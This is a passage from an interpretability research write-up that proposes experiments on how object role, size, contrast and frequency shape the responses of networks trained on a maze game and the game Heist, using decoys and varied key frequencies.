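More than one explanation could be right. Role might widen the spread by a factor of 1.5 and contrast by a factor of nine, in which case importance would have a real but minor effect. Role might also matter only for a small mouse. The crossed design can detect such a combination because it includes mice of both sizes with and without high contrast.

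A role ratio of 1 would be harder to interpret than a high one. The decoy never affects the reward, but a network has to avoid mistaking it for the mouse, so training might strengthen the response to both colours. Some networks should therefore train without a decoy, which would appear only in their test images. If their role ratio were well above 1 and the other networks' ratio were close to 1, the need to tell the two objects apart would probably explain the lower ratio.

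Researchers can't test prevalence in the maze, because every game needs a mouse to control. They can in Heist, because not every level needs all three keys. They could train some networks with a green key in half of the levels and others with a green key in a tenth, rotate the colours among the keys, and test all the networks on the same images. This would vary how often a key appears while keeping its size, contrast and function the same. It would also test the idea that frequency and importance multiply.
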